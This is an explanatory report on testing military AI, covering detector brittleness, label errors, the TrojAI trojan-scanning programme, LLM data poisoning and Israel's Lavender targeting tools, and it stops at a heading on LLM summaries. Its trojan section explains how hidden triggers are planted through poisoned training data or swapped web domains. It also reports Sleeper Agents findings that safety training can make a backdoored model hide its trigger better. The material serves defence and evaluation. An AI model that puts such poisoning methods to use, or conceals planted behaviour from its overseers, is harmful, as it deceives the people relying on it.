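A detector can use anything in its training images that helps it match the labels. If most of the tanks stand on pale sand, it can rely on pale sand around a dark rectangle, tracks in the sand, or a shadow of a certain length. Training doesn't favor the tank's own shape over these cues. In the desert, the shape and the other cues appear together, so the detector scores well whichever it uses. It can fail where some of them appear without the others.

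The same tank can look very different in another place or season. A tank 2.4 metres high casts a shadow of about 0.4 metres at noon in Baghdad in midsummer, when the sun is 80 degrees above the horizon. In Kyiv in midwinter, the noon sun reaches only about 16 degrees and the shadow is more than eight metres long, longer than the hull. Under thick cloud there is no shadow. Snow covers the tracks and turns the background from light brown to white.

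Viewing angle matters for a similar reason. An upright missile 11 metres tall and a metre wide looks long and thin from the side. From directly above, it looks like a disc about three pixels wide in an image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a detector that has learned the long shape has nothing to match.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She told Defense One that this happens when too much of the training data comes from one type of sensor or one viewpoint. More varied data is the obvious remedy, but pictures of Chinese or Russian air-defence missiles are much harder to get than the pictures of pedestrians that developers of driverless cars can take from any angle. Training a single Maven model might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point,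 click, destroy*. When the team wanted to build a submarine detector, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

Two detectors with equal test scores can therefore perform very differently in the field. Suppose model A relies mainly on a tank's outline and model B mainly on its shadow, and each finds 900 of the 1,000 tanks in a set of sunny desert images. The scores give testers no reason to prefer A. On an overcast day, A might still find 800 and B only 300. This can happen even with two models from the same company, because developers start training from random numbers, and two runs on the same images can end up relying on different cues. To tell A from B, testers need images in which outline and shadow no longer appear together, since more sunny desert images would not reveal the difference, however many there were.

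Choosing the best of many models adds another risk, because the top score may be partly luck. In 2021 and 2022, Maven's managers cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Suppose 1,500 models each had a true accuracy of 70%, and testers tried each on 100 images. Chance alone would raise the best score to about 84%, but that model's accuracy in the field would still be 70%. Testers can avoid this error by choosing a model on one set of images and measuring its accuracy on a separate set.

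### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a test set contains 950 desert images and 50 snow images. A detector gives the correct result for 90% of the desert images and 30% of the snow images:

(950 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.30) / 1,000 = (855 + 15) / 1,000 = 87%

This detector would meet a contract requirement of 85% accuracy. But the 87% figure applies only to a unit that spends 5% of its time in snow. If a unit spent 80% of its time in snow, the detector would be right 42% of the time.

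The average also hides poor calibration. If the detector's confidence is 90% on every image, the gap between confidence and accuracy over the whole set is three points. That gives an ECE of 0.03, which looks excellent, but the ECE on the snow images alone is 0.60.

An update can also raise the overall score while making the failure worse. Suppose a new version gets 92% of the desert images right but only 10% of the snow images. The overall score rises from 87% to 87.9%. A regression test that compares only overall scores would show an improvement, even though the detector now gets two-thirds fewer snow images right.

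Testers should therefore score each condition separately, but a score from 50 images is imprecise. The margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points either way. The true figure for snow could plausibly lie anywhere between 17% and 43%. That is enough to conclude that the detector does much worse in snow than in the desert. It isn't enough to tell whether a later version with 38% is really better, and the test plan later on works out how many images such a comparison needs.

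### Testing by condition

A stress test by condition changes the circumstances deliberately and records where performance breaks down. For overhead imagery it should cover at least nine conditions:

| Condition | What testers vary | Weakness they may find |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Another camera, or radar in place of visible light | Reliance on one camera's colours or noise |
| Angle | Oblique and near-vertical views | Reliance on the side profile |
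| Resolution | Pixels of 30 centimetres and of one metre | Too little detail: a tank shrinks from about 270 pixels to 25 |
| Season | The same site in summer and winter | Reliance on shadow length or bare ground |
| Weather | Clear sky, haze, thin cloud, rain | Misses when contrast is low |
| Region | Desert, jungle, farmland, city | Reliance on background |
| Object variant | New models, added armour, missing turrets | Failure on anything but the standard version |
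| Partial cover | A quarter, half or most of the vehicle under nets or trees | Misses once a key part is hidden |
| Decoys | Inflatable or wooden copies beside real vehicles | Confident false alarms |

Ideally, testers photograph the same vehicles while varying one condition. If they photograph ten launchers at an oblique angle and again from overhead an hour later, a drop in recall almost certainly comes from the angle. If they compare old oblique images of one site with new overhead images of another, they can't isolate the effect of the angle, which was also the problem in the Air Force experiment.

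Testers cannot try everything, because the nine conditions, with three settings each, give 3<sup>9</sup>, or 19,683, combinations. Changing one condition at a time from a standard case takes only 19 sets of images, but it misses failures that occur only when two conditions combine, such as low sun and partial cover. As a compromise, testers can use an orthogonal array, a method from industrial testing, which here needs 27 combinations chosen so that every pair of settings appears three times. They can then add combinations they expect in a particular mission. For a unit bound for northern Norway, they should start with snow, low sun and white nets.

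Artificial images can fill some gaps. Defense One reports that researchers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which they generate from real pictures. Testers can use similar methods to add snow or cloud to an existing photograph without changing anything else. But if developers trained the detector with the same software, it may have learned how that software draws snow, in which case it will do better in the test than in a real winter. Testers should therefore use at least some real images for each important condition. An army can photograph captured or borrowed vehicles on its own ranges, where it knows the position of each one.

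The results are most useful when scores are listed by condition, with the worst first, because a commander can act on such a list. If recall is 88% in clear weather and 35% under thin cloud, analysts can check more unflagged images on cloudy days or switch to radar. These tests will not reliably reveal a trojan, a hidden behaviour planted in the model, because testers do not know which trigger would activate it.

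### Wrong labels and near-duplicate images

All these scores depend on the labels, and labelling was a persistent problem for Maven. According to The Wire China, the team first used volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then hired a series of companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, and Manson says problems remain.

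Careless labeling usually makes a detector look less accurate than it is. Suppose a detector correctly identifies whether a vehicle is a launcher 95% of the time, but 10% of the test labels are wrong at random. The detector will agree with the labels only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10).

Consistent labelling mistakes are more dangerous than random ones, because they can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a labelling team follows a manual that wrongly classifies a certain truck with a tarpaulin as a missile launcher. The team labels both the training and the test images, so the detector learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct. Of 200 objects that the detector flags, 150 are launchers, 30 are these trucks and 20 are something else. Precision against the labels is 90%, but true precision is 75%. Replacing bored volunteers with a disciplined company may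 remove the random errors but not the consistent ones.

A second team with the same manual would make the same mistake, so agreement between labellers is weak evidence that the labels are correct. Testers need some labels that do not depend on anyone's reading of the image, such as vehicle positions on a training range or a later inspection on the ground. They can check the ordinary labels against these to estimate how many are wrong, and in which direction.

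Near-duplicate images also inflate scores. Drone video may contain 30 frames a second, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If developers randomly put 80% of all frames into the training set and the rest into the test set, about 96% of test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The detector then only has to recognise scenes that are practically the same as ones in its training set. Engineers call this data leakage. Satellite images of the same base on successive days, or overlapping pieces of one large image, cause the same problem.

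If 400 of 1,000 test images are near-copies of training images, and a detector gets 98% of those right but only 70% of the other 600, it will score 81% on the test but only about 70% on new scenes of the same kind. Developers can prevent most of this overlap by dividing the data by flight, place and date before selecting frames, so that everything from one flight or site goes into either the training set or the test set. Software that searches for closely matching images can find many of the remaining copies.

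Leakage is a particular risk after a hurried retraining like the one in Ukraine. The new models were trained on pictures of the tank column outside Kyiv, and the easiest way to test them would have been with more pictures of that column. A high score would have shown only that the detectors could find Russian tanks in a line on a winter road. Testers would have needed images from another province to learn whether the detectors could find a tank parked under trees there.

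## Hidden triggers in models: the TrojAI programme

A detector can learn a misleading cue by accident, such as the pale sand around a tank. An attacker with access to the model or its training data can also plant one on purpose. The result is a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of a traffic sign classifier whose training data include a few stop signs with yellow squares, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained model recognises ordinary stop signs but mistakes one with a yellow square for a speed limit sign.

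The trigger can also be an everyday object that is present only when the attacker wants the model to fail. IARPA (2024), the research agency of the US intelligence community, warns that an adversary could plant a trojan with such a trigger in a model that uses fatigues to distinguish possible soldiers from civilians.

An ordinary test set does not reveal a trojan, because it almost never contains the trigger. Suppose a detector gets 90% of 10,000 test images right, and a trojan makes it ignore any vehicle with a certain painted mark. If no vehicle in the test has the mark, the trojan does not affect the score. If one does, the score drops to 89.99%, and testers are unlikely to notice one more error among 1,000 others.

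### How the programme worked

IARPA announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. It wanted software that could find trojans quickly and accurately before deployment. Research teams wrote trojan scanners, programs that examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contains one. IARPA assumed that the buyer of a model cannot see how the supplier trained it.

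*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's results. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models handled images, text, computer security and simulated control tasks, and the largest had 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each round, NIST released some models and said which had trojans. It kept others on its own servers and ran the teams' scanners on them there. The teams had 1,000 models to learn from in the first image round in 2020, but only 12 in an LLM round in 2024.

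NIST first scored scanners by cross-entropy. If a scanner gives the correct answer a probability of q, its penalty for that model is −ln(q). A scanner that always answers 50% has an average penalty of 0.69, and the target in early rounds was 0.345. A scanner that gives a clean model a 99% probability of having a trojan receives a penalty of 4.6. Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties that the programme changed its main measure to AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner has an AUC of 1.

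A buyer also needs to know the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which depend on the score at which the scanner raises an alarm. The best scanners for image models typically had an AUC of about 0.93. If the scores of clean and trojaned models follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.93 allows these combinations:

| Clean models flagged (false alarms) | Trojaned models detected |
|---|---|
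| 15% | 85% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 1% | 41% |

False alarms matter more outside the programme, where far fewer than half of models are likely to have trojans. If one model in 1,000 has a trojan, a scanner with the rates in the first row flags about 176 clean models for every trojaned model it finds, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

### Inspecting a model's weights

One approach, weight analysis, looks for traces of a trojan in the model's weights. A scanner calculates statistics for the weights in each layer, such as their average, spread and largest values, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or trojaned. For example, a trigger might make an image classifier label any image as a truck. The truck class then has to respond to an unusually wide range of features, and its weights in the final layer tend to add up to much more than those of other classes. A standard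 outlier test can detect this difference.

Weight analysis is fast because the scanner doesn't run the model. One scanner checked all the models in a malware-detection round in about ten minutes. But the method needs many comparable models already known to be clean or to contain a trigger, and it becomes less reliable as models grow, because small changes can be spread over more weights. It also gives only the probability that a model contains a trigger and doesn't identify one that testers could try.

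The comparison can also fail if the models started from different random weights. Two networks may do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so weights in the same position do not correspond. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of small digit classifiers trained from random weights, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on one set of street-scene classifiers that probably started from the same pre-trained model. A tester therefore needs to know how the supplier trained the model.

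### Searching for the trigger

In the other approach, trigger inversion, testers try to reconstruct the trigger. The scanner alters clean images little by little, each time in the way that most increases the model's score for a wrong class. If one small patch makes the model assign many different images to the same wrong class, it may be the trigger. Testers can then add the patch to other images and check whether the model misclassifies those too.

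The search can take a long time, because a detector may have many classes and the patch could be anywhere in the image. In a 2022 object-detection round, scanners had ten minutes per model, but several existing ones needed 50 hours on average. A team from Purdue University and its partners built a scanner called ODSCAN that concentrated on the most promising classes and locations and finished in a few hundred seconds. The team tested it on 304 clean and 290 trojaned detectors and reported an average accuracy of 94%. If that average holds for the whole set, ODSCAN made about 36 errors, which means it found at least about 88% of the trojans and wrongly flagged at most about 12% of the clean models.

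Many false alarms occur because clean models have weaknesses that resemble trojans. On some ordinary detectors, a specially designed patch works more than half the time. A scanner's imperfect copy of a real trigger may work only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone cannot distinguish a trojan from an ordinary weakness. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for weaknesses that a model learned without an attacker, for example by associating cows with grass. In the competition these counted as false alarms, but an army would still want to know about a patch that hides launchers from its detector, whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

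Neither approach was better in every round, as these AUC scores show:

| Round | A weight-analysis method | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The weight-analysis scores all come from one method. It did well in August 2022, when all the detectors used one dataset and two designs, but was close to guessing in February 2023, when the datasets and designs were more varied. Another weight-analysis method reached 0.75 in the February round.

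### Unfamiliar triggers

NIST warns that a score on its public leaderboard applies only to the models in that test. Its staff ran scanners from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's scanners from December 2020 did well on their own round, and some also did well on the previous one, but none did well on models from February 2021. The team's later scanners did better across all three rounds. The rounds differed in several ways, so the results do not isolate the effect of the trigger.

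Researchers tested that effect more directly with 400 models that classified pictures of clothing. The triggers were either checkerboards or watermarks. Scanners trained on one kind and tested on the other reached an AUC of up to 0.99. This is encouraging, but the models were tiny and both kinds of trigger were simple patterns.

A larger change in the type of trigger caused more trouble in a 2024 competition, where entrants tried to reconstruct triggers in a form people could recognise. One entry, FEUD, was designed for patches. A hundred people saw its reconstructions and chose the trigger from eight options. For four patches, such as a clownfish, they were right 59% of the time on average. For four triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as a wood-grain texture, they were right 12.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Most other entries also did badly on the style triggers.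 The competition measured recognition by people, not whether a scanner would raise an alarm, but it illustrates how a search built for one kind of trigger can fail on another.

Scanners for LLMs achieved perfect scores under narrow conditions. In the April 2024 round, four teams reached an AUC of 1.00 on 12 models in which a fixed phrase triggered a fixed response. The testers then tried the four scanners on models with less reliable triggers, which can still be useful to an attacker who has many chances to use them. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier question-answering round, weaker triggers typically lowered AUC by less than 0.05.

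One of the four scanners, BAIT, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries possible first words and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow. This works if the trojan always produces the same sentence. If a trojan made an LLM leave one kind of event out of its summaries, BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find. Reese and colleagues consider securing today's large LLMs an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation, and the number of possible inputs is enormous.

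Removing a trojan is also difficult. The programme scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success that it eliminated by the share of normal performance that it preserved. The best image repairs scored above 0.9, while the top entry on an LLM leaderboard reproduced in the final report scored 0.52. Extra safety training may not help. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which Reese and colleagues describe, such training failed to remove planted behaviours and sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

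### The 2025 poisoning study

An attacker can plant a trojan without direct access to the model by placing altered documents where a developer will collect training data. This is called data poisoning. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

In October 2025, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger at every model size. According to The Decoder, these documents made up 0.00016% of the dataset. The researchers found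 the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model produced when the input contained a trigger string (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic limits the finding to simple, low-stakes behaviours in its own experimental setup, and The Decoder described the current risk as low. The largest model was small by the standards of leading commercial LLMs. For intelligence work, the most important limitation is probably the choice of behaviour, because an analyst would notice gibberish at once. The experiment does not establish whether 250 documents could teach a model to omit a particular fact from an otherwise normal summary, or whether that behaviour would survive the developer's later training.

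### Likelihood and records of origin

Ordinary errors are far more common than trojans. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers ran TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only moderately reassuring, because the same methods can miss unfamiliar triggers. Known attackers have used simpler means, such as hiding malicious code in model files. Insiders are also a risk. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged a model's training.

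A trojan may do most of its damage at the worst moment, because an attacker can save the trigger for the first day of an invasion, whereas snow makes a detector miss launchers whether or not a war is on. Even so, taking much testing time away from snow, new sensors and bad labels would be a mistake, because these are certain to cause errors. The best protection against trojans is probably to control where models and data come from, before anyone runs a scanner.

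Sackley, a commentator at the University of Southampton, argues in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that developers and regulators have focused on what AI systems produce and neglected the data that go into them. A useful record of origin (provenance) would name the starting model, every dataset and its supplier, the labelling team, and the person responsible for each later change. It would also include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

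Such records can expose some attacks. An attacker may download a public model, plant a trojan and upload the result under a similar name, but its hash will not match the original's. Large web datasets are often lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its contents. A hash recorded when the data was first collected reveals the replacement. Records also make scanning easier, because testers who have a clean copy of the starting model can examine only the weights that changed.

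Records cannot show that the original data were clean. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 250 million, a team that reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of them. An insider may also be able to falsify the records, so the people who train a model should not be the only ones who can edit them.

If an army finds a trojan, it can use the records to identify other models that used the same data and an earlier version it can return to. The records are just as useful for ordinary mistakes. If a labelling manual has classed a certain truck as a missile launcher, the army can find and retest every detector trained on those labels.

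## Israel's Lavender database and translation tools: what a sample check and human review can miss

Testers can score a tank detector against vehicles whose positions they know. Membership in an armed group is harder to establish, because analysts have to infer it from phone calls, contacts and informants. In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used software to make such inferences about most of Gaza's population. The best-known tool is Lavender. Almost all public information about its accuracy comes from anonymous officers, and the IDF disputes their account.

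### What the officers described

In *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned the characteristics of known members and searched for those characteristics in other people. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. Its examples of such characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

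According to the officers, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then authorised sweeping use of the system. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 Palestinians. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure that the target was a man. A check of expected civilian casualties followed.

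One person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike.

### The IDF's account

The IDF rejects this description. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and says it is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. The IDF also says it assesses the expected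 military advantage and civilian harm for each target.

The IDF (2024) wrote in a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, that it seeks to make military activity more precise through better intelligence analysis. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises two of the explanation's main points: the data tools do not generate strike orders, and a person's inclusion in the database does not by itself make an attack lawful.

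In a February 2023 lecture, Unit 8200's head of data science and AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their suspected association with a militant group. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. His description is hard to reconcile with one part of the IDF's denial, but he also said that people set the threshold and make the final decisions, which is consistent with the IDF's position.

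The two accounts of human review could both be partly true, since the IDF describes its directives and the officers describe what they did. A Washington Post investigation in late 2024, based on more than a dozen interviews, found that reviews of recommended targets took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. Others said soldiers sometimes attacked with no corroboration, or after checking only that the target was male.

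*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully verify such claims without access to the IDF's systems. If the software logged how long each officer had a file open and whether they looked at the underlying intelligence, those records could settle much of the dispute.

Later publications have added more legal and political criticism than measurement. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss their conclusion that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. No independent audit of the 90% figure appears to be public.

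### Learning from a list of known militants

Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning. The training data contain some people labelled as militants and a much larger unlabelled group, which includes civilians and unidentified militants. The algorithm learns what distinguishes the labelled people from the rest. If an unlabelled person gets a high score, nobody can tell from the training data whether the software has found a militant or made a mistake.

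It is also difficult to convert such a score into a probability. Suppose 20% of the people with a certain profile are on the list of known militants. If the list contains half of all militants, about 40% of the people with that profile are militants. If it contains only a quarter of them, the figure is 80%. With c for the share of militants who are on the list:

probability of being a militant = probability of being on the list / c

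Analysts therefore need a good estimate of how many militants there are. The formula also assumes that the list is a random sample of them, which was probably untrue in Gaza. B. told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the known militants were probably more senior than most of the people Lavender was meant to find, a distribution shift between the training data and the task.

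### What a 90% result establishes

Suppose the staff checked 300 people and found that 270 had been marked correctly. At 95% confidence, the true share marked correctly is between about 86% and 93%. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people, between about 2,600 and 5,200 of them would have been marked wrongly.

Three hundred is a reasonable size for a random sample. Checking 3,000 people would have narrowed the range to 89–91%. The larger problem is that the staff examined only people whom Lavender had selected, so the 90% measures precision, not recall.

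Precision also depends on the threshold. B. said the army was under constant pressure to produce more targets and attacked at a lower threshold on days when it had too few. The 37,000 was a peak, and the number changed with the threshold. The table shows how this could work, with invented numbers for a population that includes 36,000 militants:

| Threshold | People marked | Militants among them | Precision | Recall |
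|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 90% | 50% |
| 70 | 30,000 | 23,000 | 77% | 64% |
| 60 | 45,000 | 27,000 | 60% | 75% |

If staff found 90% accuracy in a sample taken at a threshold of 80, officers might still quote that figure after lowering the threshold to 70, even though half of the 10,000 people this added would not be militants. Lowering it again to 60 would add another 15,000 people, 73% of whom would not be militants.

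At a threshold of 80, this imaginary tool misses as many militants as it finds. Analysts could estimate recall, the share of militants the tool finds, by keeping a few hundred confirmed militants out of the training data and counting how many of them score above the threshold. The estimate would be too high if unknown militants resemble those in the training data less closely than the held-out ones do.

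### Definitions and phones

The check also depended on who counted as a militant. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Because Hamas governed Gaza, far more people had some affiliation with it than belonged to its military wing.

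If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted these errors as successes. If 30 of the 270 confirmed people were police officers or civil defence workers, for example, precision under the narrower definition would be 80%. None of the public accounts explains which definition the checkers used or what evidence they had. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they would also have repeated any mistake about who owned a phone.

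According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. A check made in October cannot account for phones that change hands later. If 2% of the phones passed to someone else each week, a precision of 90% would fall to about 74% after ten weeks (0.90 × 0.98<sup>10</sup>), even if nobody changed the software or the threshold.

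Displacement may add further errors. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* notes that people in a devastated territory change phones and move repeatedly to survive. Both habits reportedly raise a person's score, so civilians could look more like militants as the war goes on.

A repeated check would have revealed a decline of this size. Suppose staff drew 100 marked people at random every week and raised an alarm if 83 or fewer were correct. If true precision were still 90%, they would raise a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If it had dropped to 74%, they would raise the alarm in about 98% of weeks. They would need a separate sample for each threshold in use, and the checkers would have to establish each person's role and current phone without seeing the score.

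Some of Abraham's sources defended the statistical approach. One said it was not worth an officer's time to verify a junior militant in wartime. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He would be right if grieving soldiers made more mistakes than the software, but nobody has published a test of the two on the same cases.

Even if the 90% accuracy figure is reliable, it is an average across the list and doesn't show whether a particular target was correctly identified. Human Rights Watch objects that a suspicion score reverses the presumption in the laws of war that a person is a civilian. The harm from each error also depends on who is nearby. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target in the first weeks of the war, but the IDF's statement about individual assessments contradicts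 this.

### Mistakes in translations, transcripts and documents

Target files also contain intercepted conversations, many in Arabic, which Israeli analysts may read in machine translation. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the IDF used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages. An intelligence officer told the AP that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect translations into Hebrew.

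In one case, the software mistranslated an Arabic word that means "payment" but also describes the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade, and the person verifying the translation did not notice at first. People talking about payments could have ended up on target lists. The officer said he happened to be there and caught the error.

He also found an Excel spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, attached to several people's profiles. It listed at least 1,000 students taking exams in one area of Gaza, and the system had misidentified them as potential militants. The officer said it was the only incriminating evidence in those files. A reader could have seen the mistake by opening the spreadsheet and understanding its title, but not by seeing only that the profile contained a suspicious document.

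The IDF told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. It said its AI tools produced targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and declined to answer detailed questions about commercial AI products. Someone did verify the translation in the payment case, so requiring a review was not enough on its own.

Transcription can introduce errors before translation begins. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its speech-recognition model, sometimes invents text, including violent rhetoric. Company data seen by the Associated Press showed that the IDF made heavy use of transcription tools and OpenAI models, but not which models. There is no public evidence that an invented sentence reached a target file. An analyst would have to go back to the audio to find one.

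The Washington Post described internal audits of the IDF's language tools. One found that some Arabic software failed to recognize important slang, and another found a tool less accurate than a human officer. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. Flagging every use of the word would give analysts too many false alarms, but ignoring it would mean missing references to bombs. The IDF replied that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and that an officer must approve every recommendation.

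Errors become harder to trace as a finding moves up the chain of command. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and those from human sources. An analyst could open the evidence behind a prediction, but a commander reading the daily report had no sign that the prediction might need checking. An LLM that summarises the report adds another step between the commander and the original words.

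In 2017, years before the war, Israeli police wrongfully arrested a Palestinian worker because Facebook's translation software had turned his "good morning" post into a call to hurt people, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Almost any Arabic speaker could have prevented that mistake, whereas a reviewer missed the payment error.

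Reviewers can estimate how many errors they have overlooked. Suppose two linguists separately check the same 1,000 translated calls. One finds 40 errors and the other 30, and 20 errors appear on both lists. The second linguist found half of the first one's errors, so presumably about half of all errors, which gives a total of

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the two linguists found 50 errors, so about ten remain. This estimate assumes that they work independently. If both read the machine's fluent Hebrew before listening to the call, they will tend to overlook the same errors, and the true total will be higher than estimated. At least one of them should translate from the audio without seeing the machine's version.

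### Counting civilians by their phones

A soldier told the Post about another calculation that a commander could easily misread. His unit used software to estimate how many civilians remained in an area of northern Gaza where the army planned to bomb about 50 buildings. The software counted the mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided that count by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light, and the case could go to a commander.

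Suppose a district has 1,000 residents, all at home. If 500 are children without phones and half of the adults' phones have run out of power, the tower detects 250 phones. The software marks the district green, although nobody has left. The soldier said that without AI the army might have phoned people to see whether they were at home, which would have been slower but more accurate. A few dozen such calls to districts marked green would have tested the formula with little effort.

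### Whether human review works

The IDF's main answer to these reports is that people examine the outputs. This review protects civilians only to the extent that reviewers reject wrong outputs. The check that B. described, listening for a male voice, would have rejected very few. It would catch a phone that a target had given to his wife, but not one that he had given to his son. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. Removing the 20 women would raise precision from 90% to about 92%.

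A reviewer can also appear accurate without catching any errors. At a precision of 90%, an officer who approves every name is right nine times out of ten. B. said that officers made more thorough checks at first and stopped after seeing that the system was usually right. That is understandable, but it leaves no one to catch the remaining errors. Commanders should judge reviewers by the share of wrong outputs they reject, since their overall agreement with the software is bound to be high.

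Automation bias makes such rejections less likely. Human Rights Watch cites studies, some on military uses, in which people examined digital tools' outputs less closely and sometimes kept relying on them despite contradictory information. Mimran told the Associated Press that some people might be lazy and others might be afraid to contradict the machine and be wrong. The officer who caught the translation error worried about colleagues, some younger than 20, who had to find targets quickly. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raised similar concerns about over-reliance.

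These accounts make automation bias plausible in Israel's targeting units, but they do not measure it. An army could measure it by testing its own officers on 200 files with known answers, 100 on militants and 100 on civilians whom the software had scored highly. Two officers would judge each file, and one of them, chosen at random, would see the score. For a fair comparison, this would give 100 judgements of civilian files with the score visible and 100 without it.

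Suppose officers reject 80 of the 100 civilian files when they cannot see the score, but only 55 when they can. Seeing the score has lowered their detection of errors by 25 percentage points, plus or minus about 13. The experiment must also include the militant files, because an officer who rejected everybody would catch every error. The effect may be small when officers have an hour per file and large when they have 20 seconds, so the army should repeat the experiment under realistic time limits.

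Abraham's sources said there was no time for longer reviews, but the Post's figures suggest that the shortage of time came partly from the pace at which the army chose to attack. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the targeting centre early in the war. If each had spent eight hours a day on reviews, they could have given all 37,000 people half an hour each in about eight days, or five hours each in 77 days. This is only a rough guide, because the soldiers had other targets to examine and the list kept changing.

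Outsiders may be unable to tell which step failed, even after a fatal mistake. In November 2023 an Israeli airstrike in southern Lebanon hit a car and killed three girls and their grandmother. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed to the Associated Press that it was a mistake. An intelligence officer said AI had probably pinpointed a residence and that the error could have happened at any point, from faulty earlier information to the choice of the wrong vehicle. The IDF denied using AI during the strike itself but refused to say whether AI had helped select the target.

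## Language models that summarise intelligence

A reviewer can check a translation against one recording, but checking a language model's summary may mean reading 50 reports, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

### Confirmed and reported uses

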